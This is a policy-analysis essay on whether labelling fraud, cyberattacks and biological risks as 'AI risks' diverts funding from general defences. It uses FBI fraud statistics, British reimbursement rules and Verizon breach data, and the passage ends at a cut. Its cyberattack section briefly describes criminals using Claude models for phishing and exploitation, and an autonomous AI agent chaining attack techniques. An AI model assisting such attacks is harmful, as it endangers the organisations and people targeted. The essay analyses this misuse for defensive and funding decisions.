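# The opportunity cost of framing existing societal risks as AI risks

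## The claim and how to test it

Cyberattacks, epidemics, fraud and disinformation did damage long before modern artificial intelligence, and governments and companies already had defences against all four. Officials, researchers and AI companies now often describe these dangers as AI risks. Some critics think this framing diverts money and staff to measures aimed at AI and away from cheaper ones that would stop the same harm whatever its source. Others see worry about AI as the best chance in years to fund defences that governments have neglected. The disagreement is largely about facts, so a funder can test it case by case, checking where a given budget came from, what it would otherwise have bought, and how much harm each purchase prevents.

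### Old harms under a new name

AI framing means describing a harm that existed before AI as a risk from AI, in a speech, budget, law or funding call. Phishing is an example. For decades, attackers worked by hand, searching social media for a company's employees, writing each of them a convincing email and collecting the passwords of those who clicked a link. Language models now write the emails faster, and a minister who announces a fund against "AI-powered phishing" is using AI framing.

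In biology, the fear is that someone will use AI to create a pandemic virus. The method would be new, but according to the essay *AI Could Break Things*, the most likely result is a familiar sort of virus that spreads much as Covid or influenza does. In fraud, criminals have long phoned victims from forged numbers and posed as a bank or a relative. Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech, improves the impersonation but leaves the rest of the scheme unchanged. Disinformation may not need false statements. *AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did. A propagandist can have a model summarise real news accurately and add the misleading context by hand.

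Defences are either general or AI-specific. General measures, such as patching software, filtering email, delaying suspicious payments and ventilating public buildings, work whether or not the attacker uses AI. AI-specific measures act only on AI systems or on AI-made attacks and content. For example, a company might train its model to refuse certain requests, or a bank might buy a detector for synthetic voices. Budget labels do not always show which kind of defence is being funded. A government may well fund screening of synthetic DNA orders under "AI security", even though screening hinders bioterrorists whether or not they use a chatbot.

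Marginal risk is the harm AI adds beyond what would happen anyway with existing tools. AI share is the fraction of recorded harm in which somebody reported that AI played a part. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that most malicious use of AI consists of producing text, code or media, for example to draft phishing lures, translate content or summarise stolen data. Each break-in that uses AI this way raises the AI share, but many of the thieves could have managed with ordinary translation software, and for them the marginal risk is close to zero. For example, if criminals carry out 1,000 scams of equal size in a year, 400 of them involve AI, and 350 of those would have happened without it, the AI share is 40 per cent, but AI added only 50 scams, or 5 per cent of the total.

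The opportunity cost of putting money, staff or attention to one use is the value of the best alternative given up. If a consumer agency spends $1 million on detecting cloned voices and would otherwise have spent it on getting banks to delay suspicious transfers, the opportunity cost is the fraud those delays would have stopped. Moving money from a general measure to an AI-labelled one in this way is called diversion. Money is additive if nobody would have spent it on the problem without the AI label. Real budgets probably mix the two, and the diversion fraction is the share of AI-labelled spending, from 0 to 1, that would otherwise have gone to general measures.

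### The case against the label

Narayanan and Kapoor made the claim most directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that societies should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They accept that governments may be investing far too little against dangers such as pandemics, and they write that if concern about attackers using AI adds urgency, that "would be a good outcome". They call it "highly counterproductive" to reframe existing risks as AI risks and prioritize AI-specific measures. Because they object to the two in combination, their criticism would not apply to a minister who gives a speech about AI and bioterrorism and then funds better ventilation.

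They argue that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is in the linked page or the attacker's own software, which the model has no access to. To ensure that its model never helped a phisher, a company would have to stop it from writing any emails, including marketing. They therefore conclude that the main defences must be placed where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanning, browser warnings about malicious sites, operating-system protections and staff training, all developed against human attackers. In cybersecurity, it means strengthening the existing programmes for finding software flaws.

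For biology, they point to the purchase and screening of materials, since information about pathogens is already on the internet and the harder steps are obtaining raw materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Lawmakers once treated information about weapons as an internet risk. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress later passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan recount this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

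The second essay also offers a guess about why a government would choose the weaker measure. General defences need legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the essay expresses doubt that the United States government is good at any of this. Restrictions on AI companies need only executive action, and the burden falls on the firms that make the technology. This is a plausible account of how diversion might happen, but it is an interpretation of American politics with no budget figures to support it. The two essays give good reasons to think that general measures often prevent more harm per dollar, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the AI label has taken money away from those measures.

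A more formal tool came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their subject was open models, general-purpose AI systems whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) anyone can download. Some people wanted to restrict such models because criminals might misuse them. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much misuse open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search, and they set out six steps for an answer:

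1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders can adapt to the new part of the risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, on subjects including voice-cloning scams, spear-phishing, biosecurity and disinformation, against these steps. In six, the analysis was incomplete. They concluded that these studies might be right, but did not show on their own that open models had raised the risk to society.

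They worked through two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers, which bombard a program with inputs until it breaks, and defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but an open model can be tuned to depict a specific person, needs no expertise once somebody has tuned it, and in many cases runs on a phone. Calling this second harm an AI risk may therefore be quite accurate. The framework can help a funder judge what AI adds to a risk, but not what to fund, because it has no way of weighing benefits against risks and leaves out the opportunity cost of keeping a model closed.

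The low rating for software flaws is also out of date. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026 *Claude Mythos Is Redefining the Cyberthreat Landscape*, from the information security professional body ISACA, described a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find flaws and link them into a working attack, which only a few elite specialists could do before. ISACA said the model cuts the time to exploit a new flaw from days or weeks to hours, but that the underlying types of flaw are the same and basic security hygiene is still valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves now accept that AI might upset the balance for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

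The choice of baseline matters too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small increases in risk from successive model releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable alone. If five releases in a row each raised yearly harm by 10 per cent (an invented rate), the total rise would be 61 per cent, but an analyst who compared each model only with the one before it would see a rise of 10 per cent each time.

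Not everyone accepts that defences belong mainly outside the model, either. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants them several points but rejects blanket statements in either direction, because some interventions work best in the model and others in the system or its setting. Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, go further in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They concede that limits on who can build or use AI systems almost always hinder some good uses, but expect such limits to become increasingly justified for certain high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so a model needs no context to refuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner rejects a strategy built mainly on keeping capable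 models out of the wrong hands, but is open to each of its components having some place in a wider plan.

### The wake-up call

The opposite view also starts from the observation that the harms are old. People therefore already know measures that would help, but often nobody has paid for them. *AI Could Break Things* gives several examples. Governments spent trillions of dollars coping with Covid but have failed to prioritise relatively cheap protection against the next pandemic: cleaner indoor air, broad-spectrum vaccines, wastewater monitoring that spots a new virus early, and standby factories for tests and vaccines. Phone companies could make caller ID harder to forge, but institutional inertia has delayed the fix. Mobile carriers could tighten the procedures that let a thief move a victim's number to another SIM card and receive the victim's login codes. Security standards reward ticking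 boxes. On this view, alarm about AI is an opportunity to push for such measures, and anyone who warns that AI will enable bioterrorism should also be asking for better air circulation.

The argument has since moved to cybersecurity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* calls the model "a wake up call" and tells defenders to assume that hostile states will eventually build equivalents.

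This is hard to fault as a description of what should happen, but *AI Could Break Things* offers it only as a hope ("perhaps"), and some evidence suggests it isn't happening. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that the American federal record on resilience was still underwhelming after several years of loud public concern about AI. The recent effort they could cite on cyber risk was a letter of recommendations from members of Congress. This evidence doesn't help the diversion claim much either, because if general defences were neglected both before and after the alarm, the AI label may have changed very little.

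### Four links

The claim that AI framing has an opportunity cost is a chain, and it fails if any one of its links fails.

1. The AI label draws attention to a harm.
2. The attention moves money or staff.
3. The money or staff comes out of general measures.
4. Those general measures would have prevented more harm per dollar than the AI-labelled spending does.

The diversion claim and the wake-up call argument both depend on the first two links but differ on the third. Under the diversion claim, the money would come out of general measures, while under the wake-up call argument it would be new money, some of which would go to those measures.

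Critics have long said that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. This is evidence against the simplest view of attention, in which one worry pushes out another. But the headlines compared AI risks with each other, and none compared AI-written phishing, for example, with phishing in general. The experiments also measured only individual concern.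 A review of research on how people humanise chatbots, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the result leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) provide a useful model for testing the link from attention to money. They split the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into premises, and ask three questions about each supposed effect of that talk: whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and, if so, whether it would distract from present harms. One supposed effect is inflated investment in AI. Funding for generative AI has nearly octupled since 2022, reaching $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. They suggest that ChatGPT prompted both the investment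 and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both future and present risks. The same three questions can be asked of any programme with AI in its title. Attention may lead only to speeches, or it may lead further through securitization, the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

The third link is the hardest to test because it depends on what would have happened without the label. Nobody records that, so an analyst has to infer it from earlier budget plans, the stated reasons for a cut, or similar agencies that had no AI programme. If the complaint that general defences are chronically underfunded is right, large-scale diversion seems less likely, because a programme with almost no money has little to lose, though it could still lose money it was about to receive.

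The fourth link compares what the two kinds of measure achieve, and here some arithmetic helps.

### The arithmetic

The value per dollar of a measure is

v = H × s × r / c

where H is the yearly harm in dollars, s is the share of that harm the measure can reach, r is the fraction of that share it removes, and c is its yearly cost. Suppose that a type of telephone fraud costs victims $1 billion a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A payment delay costs $10 million to run, reaches a quarter of the losses and removes a fifth of what it reaches. It prevents $50 million of harm, so v = 5. A detector for cloned voices also costs $10 million. It can act only on the 5 per cent of losses that involve cloned voices, but it removes 40 per cent of those. It prevents $20 million, so v = 2. The detector works twice as well where it applies and is still worth less than half as much,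 because it reaches so little. If cloned voices came to account for 12.5 per cent of losses, the two measures would tie.

Marginal risk affects r, because a scammer whose cloned voice is blocked may go back to using a human accomplice. If half the fraud that the detector stops returned this way, r would fall from 40 to 20 per cent and the detector's value from 2 to 1. The cost c should include the burden on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, which has to stop trusting realistic images, for instance. Restrictions on models also burden others by blocking legitimate work.

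For a rare catastrophe, H is the yearly probability multiplied by the damage, so the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates for AI have no sound basis because there is no set of similar past events to draw on. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* partly criticizes them for setting some risks aside as speculative. A funder can avoid some of this dispute by trying several values of H. Where both measures act on the same H, as in the fraud example, H cancels out of the comparison.

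Now let B be a budget that carries the AI label, and d the diversion fraction. Without the label, d × B would have gone to general measures and prevented d × B × v_general of harm. With it, the whole budget prevents B × v_AI. The loss is the difference:

loss = B × (d × v_general − v_AI)

In another invented case, B = $10 million, v_general = 5 and v_AI = 2. The last column of the table adds the assumption that the alarm about AI also brings $2 million of new money to general measures.

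| Diversion fraction d | Harm the AI-labelled budget prevents | Harm the diverted money would have prevented | Result | Result with $2 million of new money for general measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $50 million | loss of $30 million | loss of $20 million |
| 0.4 | $20 million | $20 million | break-even | gain of $10 million |
| 0.2 | $20 million | $10 million | gain of $10 million | gain of $20 million |

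The break-even point is v_AI / v_general, here 2/5. So an AI-specific measure that is much worse per dollar can still leave the public better off if most of its money isn't diverted from general measures. If the label brings an amount G of new money to general measures, the loss shrinks by G × v_general. The wake-up call argument relies on G being large. At full diversion, G must be $6 million to cancel the $30 million loss.

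The formula favors the label by treating additive money as if it had no other use, although a treasury that had not spent it on fraud might have spent it on road safety. If that other use prevented $1 of harm per dollar, the break-even diversion fraction in the example would drop from 0.4 to 0.25. The formula can also be biased against the label if v is estimated from past averages. v should be the value of the next dollar, and an agency that has already patched most of its machines will get less than its past average from further patching.

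### Common errors

Reading an AI share as marginal risk is the most common mistake, and it usually overstates AI's importance. The share can also understate AI's role, because many victims cannot tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them, so reports may miss AI altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor say that strikingly little is known about how attackers actually use AI, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports and so reflects what the press chooses to cover. A low share also would not show that the marginal risk was low if AI had made possible even one attack that nobody could otherwise have carried out.

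People also mistake two budget changes in the same year for cause and effect. Suppose an agency's AI programme grows by $10 million while its patching grants shrink by $10 million. The matching sums suggest diversion, but a legislature may have planned the cut two years earlier, or a new administration may have favoured one programme and disliked the other for unrelated reasons. A document linking the two changes, such as a request to reprogramme funds from one line to the other, is far better evidence than the coincidence. People can make the same mistake in the other direction, crediting an AI scare as a wake-up call when a general programme grows after it.

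The claim also assumes that the budget is fixed. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction by AI a global priority necessarily diverts attention and resources from other AI harms, and probably from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change too. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can consider only so many risks. The limit on laws does hold in any single year, but money is less fixed because governments borrow and philanthropists enter fields they had ignored, so "necessarily" is too strong. They also acknowledge that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. The fixed-budget assumption holds better for scarce staff, since an agency with three people who understand payment fraud cannot hire a fourth overnight. A funder may therefore need two values of d for the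 same programme, one for its money and a higher one for its staff's time.

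## Fraud: how much of the loss involves AI, and what reduces it

Measurement can start with fraud because an official count exists. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects the public's reports of online crime, and for 2025 it recorded for the first time how many of them mentioned AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Complaints that mentioned AI numbered 22,364 (2.2 per cent) and accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3 per cent).

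Investment fraud, in which victims put money into fake trading platforms or clubs, accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-labelled losses. Even there, the AI share is only $632 million of $8.6 billion, or 7.3 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for all other crime types combined.

| Crime type | All losses | AI-labelled losses | AI share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-labelled |
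|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% | $24,600 | $27,200 |
| Employment | $363m | $13m | 3.5% | $14,700 | $18,200 |
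| Everything reported | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

The breakdown by crime type leaves out about 8,900 of the AI complaints and $95 million of the AI losses, so some of these shares may be slightly low. If all the missing losses were from investment fraud, AI's share of investment fraud losses would be 8.4 per cent.

### How a complaint gets the AI label

IC3 sorts complaints by crime type and can then add a "descriptor" for the tool involved. The AI descriptor covers any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. A complaint about a fake site promising profits from an "AI trading bot" qualifies, even if the criminals used no AI. The whole loss also counts when AI played a small part, such as translating a few messages in a months-long romance scam. Both kinds of complaint would make the figure for AI-related losses too high.

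It may also be too low. The FBI cites the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* says the gap suggests that most victims cannot recognise AI's involvement. But the gap would be the same if most investment scammers had not used AI, so it is not enough to show which explanation is true.

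Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) gives a higher share. It surveyed 5,173 American adults, and 12 per cent of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake. Gallup asked victims directly about AI, whereas the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if it mentions AI. Asking directly probably catches cases that victims would not have thought to mention, but also some wrong guesses. The 12 per cent is a share of scams, not of dollars lost, and it excludes crimes such as card skimming unless somebody personally tricked the victim. Only 13 per cent of the scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

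The Consumer Federation of America put the true loss at $148.2 billion and the AI-enabled part at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It got both figures by multiplying the FBI's by about seven, so the AI share is still 4.3 per cent and the estimate adds no new information about it.

None of these shares is the marginal risk, since many of the scammers would have managed without AI. The FBI did not use the AI descriptor in earlier years, so there is no trend to examine. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. If none of the AI-labelled losses would have happened without AI, AI would account for about a fifth of that rise. If the true AI share of losses were 12 per cent, as in Gallup's count of scams, this upper limit would be nearer three-fifths. The data fit a marginal risk anywhere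 from near zero to about three-fifths of the rise.

Britain's main fraud figures are grouped by how the payment was made. Total losses in 2025 were £1.28 billion, up 4 per cent, and investment fraud rose 40 per cent to a record £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Commentators linked these losses to AI. The consumer group Which? (2026) said the rise in bank-transfer scams highlighted the sophistication of "AI-driven scams". City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* took the fact that two-thirds of such cases began online as a sign of AI use, though online fraud long predates chatbots. In the US, Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge* described familiar scams as "now powered by artificial intelligence" and costing billions, although the losses labelled as AI-related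 were under one billion.

### Stopping the message and checking the name

General measures can act at several points between the first message and the criminal's bank account, and sender registries act earliest. A registry lists which organisations may send texts under a given name, such as a bank's, and phone companies block or mark texts from anyone else who uses it. In Gallup's survey, 10 per cent of scams began with a text, 15 per cent with a phone call and 17 per cent with a purchase on a website. A registry can therefore stop at most about a tenth of scams at the start, and in practice fewer, because scammers can also text from ordinary numbers. Texts played some part in 45 per cent of scams, but victims who receive one later in a scam often already believe the sender.

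With payee-name checks, the bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they differ. This should work best against business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or lawyer and sends new payment details. In one case the FBI describes, an elderly house buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million after receiving an email that appeared to come from a title company. The receiving account belonged to another scam victim, so a name check would probably have exposed the mismatch, however well the email was written. Business email compromise makes up 15 per cent of the losses reported to IC3, which gives a rough idea of how much of the loss the checks could address. They do little for somebody who willingly pays a fake investment adviser.

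### Holding and freezing payments

Banks can also stop a payment before it leaves. Payment Expert (2026) reports that British banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. That figure counts only unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, which still cost £703.4 million. Including the £576.4 million that victims were tricked into sending lowers it to about 57p. Banks are much better at spotting a thief using a customer's card than at spotting a customer who is being tricked.

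Once a victim has sent a payment, speed matters most. The FBI runs a recovery team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before the criminals move it on. In 2025 it acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. The frozen amount equals three-quarters of all AI-labelled losses in the country. A freeze can also protect later victims. A month after the Missouri case, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment and the sending bank recalled it.

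But the team sees only a small part of the problem. Complainants aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, and the team tried to freeze $65 million of it.

A second FBI programme, Operation Level Up, finds people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warns them. It reached 3,780 victims in 2025, of whom 78 per cent did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that it saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though that figure depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid. An AI-specific measure would probably not have helped them more, because the warning works whether a person or an AI model is talking to the victim.

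### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into transferring money. Reimbursement is capped at £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. This gave receiving banks a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money, which had previously cost the banks little. No other country requires this, according to the Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers.

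The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which unusually estimates both benefits and costs. Frontier found that the monthly value of these scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and compliance. That leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million a year, or between £1.30 and £1.66 of fraud prevented for each pound of cost, which provides an empirical estimate for the break-even calculation. The net gain rightly excludes reimbursement, which moves a loss from the victim to the bank without preventing it.

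The evidence that the rule caused the fall is decent but not conclusive. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, as one would expect if the new liability caused the improvement. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the rule, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier thinks its estimate is conservative, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule, but it could not quantify this effect.

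UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects to Frontier's method. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows the same type of fraud rising by 19 per cent in 2025. UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier uses the date of the payment. Investment scams can take a long time to surface, so many of those closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. But Frontier's figures miss recent scams that victims have not noticed yet, as UK Finance (2026) points out. Frontier accepts this limit and draws no conclusion about long-running scams. The rule's effect is therefore least certain for investment fraud, the category in which American victims most often mention AI.

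Frontier found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected fraud levels, despite a common worry that people who expect a refund become careless, and only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says firms rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The rule may still change, and the regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

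### Going after the compounds

Police can also pursue the people who run the scams. According to the FBI, organised criminals in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, using trafficked people as forced labour. This type of fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, eight times the total for all fraud labelled as involving AI. A new American task force is investigating the compounds where these criminals operate and trying to cut off their internet and social media accounts, but it is too recent to have measurable results.

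In India, joint operations with the FBI against call centres have led to more than 475 arrests since 2022. One raid in December 2025 broke up a network linked to $48.7 million in losses. Meanwhile, American complaints about tech-support and government-impersonation scams, the types the FBI associates with call centres, rose by half in a year, to about 80,000. Complaints might have risen more without the arrests, but raids at this scale have not reduced the total.

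### What a detector could reach

The main AI-specific measures are tools that detect cloned voices and deepfake video. A voice detector might check a phone call for signs of synthetic speech and warn the person who answers, or the bank. The best-known use of voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a parent or grandparent hears what sounds like a relative begging for money. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to these scams in 2025, about $1 of every $4,000 in reported losses. Adding all the AI-labelled losses from business email compromise and fake job applicants brings the total to about $48 million, but much of that involves written emails, which a voice detector can't check.

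Detection could help more with investment fraud, since some of the $632 million in losses involves fake videos of celebrities or chief executives. Social media companies could screen advertisements for these videos. They could also check who is paying for financial advertisements, which would stop fraudulent ones that use real footage as well. Detecting chatbot-written conversations would help little, because honest people use the same tools to write. By the FBI's count, perfect detectors of every kind, used everywhere, could have prevented at most 4.3 per cent of reported losses, and less once some criminals had gone back to working without AI.

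### If AI makes scams cheaper

The strongest reply is that the trend matters more than today's shares. A scam is worth attempting if the chance of success times the money taken exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose, using invented costs, that a conversation takes $50 of labour and a chatbot cuts this to $1. If a successful scam yields $500, the median loss in Gallup's survey, the scammer needs one success in ten to break even without the chatbot and one in 500 with it. Many people who were not worth the effort then become targets. The FBI says investment scammers already use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations.

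If this were happening on a large scale, we should see many more scams, mostly small ones. The evidence is mixed. Frontier found that scam payments in Britain increased again in spring and summer 2025, mainly among lower-value scams. Total confirmed fraud cases in Britain also rose 11 per cent to a record 4.06 million, but much of that was card fraud, which doesn't require talking to the victim. In the United States, phishing complaints fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, but complaints from people over 60 rose from under 3,000 to 48,000. Losses to business email compromise, where fluent machine-written emails ought to help most, were only 3 per cent higher than in 2023. Investment fraud losses grew by about $2 billion in each of the past two years, which is alarming but not an acceleration.

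Complaints to American authorities are a poor guide to small scams, however. Gallup found that victims reported 20 per cent of scams costing $2,000 or more to federal authorities, but only 3 per cent of those under $125. Large numbers of small AI-run scams could therefore go mostly uncounted, which may partly explain why the average AI-labelled loss in the FBI's data is nearly twice the overall average, when the cheap-scam theory would predict a smaller one.

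A rise in the number of scams would favour measures that run automatically over those that depend on staff. The FBI's recovery team handled about eleven incidents a day in 2025. If reports doubled and its staff did not, the team would have to turn cases away or reach each one later, when less of the money was still in the account. The rise would not by itself favour detectors, because a bank's hold on a suspicious transfer also becomes more valuable when there are more scams to stop.

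## Cyberattacks: what AI has changed, and what the basics still prevent

The FBI labels fraud complaints that mention AI, but break-ins are harder to label because victims rarely see whether the attacker used it. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, sorts breaches by how the attackers got in, so an exploited software flaw counts the same whether a person or an AI model found it. The report draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding breaches that began with staff mistakes or insider misuse, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of cases, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and with stolen login details in 13 per cent, down from 22.

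Part of that change comes from how Verizon classified breaches. It added a category for pretexting, in which the attacker uses a false identity to talk a victim into something, and moved some cases there from stolen logins. Under the old categories, stolen logins would account for 16 per cent. Verizon also collected more cases in bulk than before from large public extortion and spying campaigns, which may have raised the share for software flaws if those campaigns relied on such flaws. The figures cover only the first step of an attack. Across all stages, attackers abused login details in 39 per cent of breaches, more often than they used any other method.

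### How 31 per cent became an AI figure

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reported as its main finding that 31 per cent of breaches started with exploited flaws "in an AI world". It also mentioned that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" were in the news at the time. Shepardson's Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), opened by saying that AI-detected vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials. The wording suggests that the story merged that remark with the finding. Reuters later rewrote the opening. GMA News' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* carries the new version, but its headline still calls the breaches AI-related.

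Other outlets were blunter. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credits AI with helping hackers exploit flaws in 31 per cent of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber-response team, repeated this in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine for hospital managers, ran *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds*. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* avoided the mistake by leaving AI out of its headline, and TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* pointed out that the data predate the strongest models. On the day the report appeared, the security practitioner jcmunera (2026) predicted in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that headlines would oversimplify the report's section on AI.

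A funder who accepted the misreading would conclude that AI's share of breaches was at least 31 per cent. The true share is unknown. It could be higher, since stolen logins and phishing may also have involved AI, but the 31 per cent figure is not evidence either way.

### What attackers used AI for

Verizon's section on AI uses different data, covering 793 malicious users of the Claude models whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their requests to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The typical user asked for help with about 15 techniques, and a few asked for help with 40 or 50. (Verizon's web page for the report mistakenly gives the 15 techniques as "15%".) Where users wanted help getting into a system, 44 per cent of the techniques involved phishing and 32 per cent involved exploiting flaws. The 32 per cent is based on requests to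 a chatbot, so its closeness to the 31 per cent figure for breaches is a coincidence.

To find out whether AI was creating new kinds of attack, Verizon's analysts counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. They concluded that AI was mostly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but added that this might be out of date by publication.

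Phishing gives a rough check on how much AI has helped attackers. Verizon's analysts had earlier found that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled, yet attackers got in through phishing in 16 per cent of breaches, the same as the year before. Better-written emails do not seem to have got attackers into more companies. They may have helped attackers cheat individuals, whom the report does not cover.

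However, Verizon's count of rare techniques could miss something important. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer analysis of much the same accounts, notes that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that decides for itself what to do next. If an agent combined old techniques into an attack, it would look ordinary by Verizon's measure even if no human team could have run it as quickly.

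### Slower patching

The report's figures on patching can be explained without AI. They cover flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the listed flaws they had in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The data suggest that organisations are falling behind on patching because of workload, rather than because talk of AI has distracted the people who do it. The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11, and scanners found 527 million individual cases of such flaws, up from 296 million. Organisations fixed about 64 million of these cases before the flaw reached the catalogue, 30 per cent more than in 2024, but the share they fixed that early fell from 17 to 12 per cent. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*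 (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the billion records behind these figures came from Qualys, which sells software for managing patches. That is a reason for some caution about the gloomy tone, though not obviously about the counts.

Nearly half of the listed flaws with recent attack activity were attacked almost every day. Of these, 80 per cent had been public since before 2024, so nobody needed AI to find them.

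### What changed in 2026

The breach records end in October 2025, and none of the other figures extends past February 2026. The argument that AI has since changed the threat rests on three developments, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

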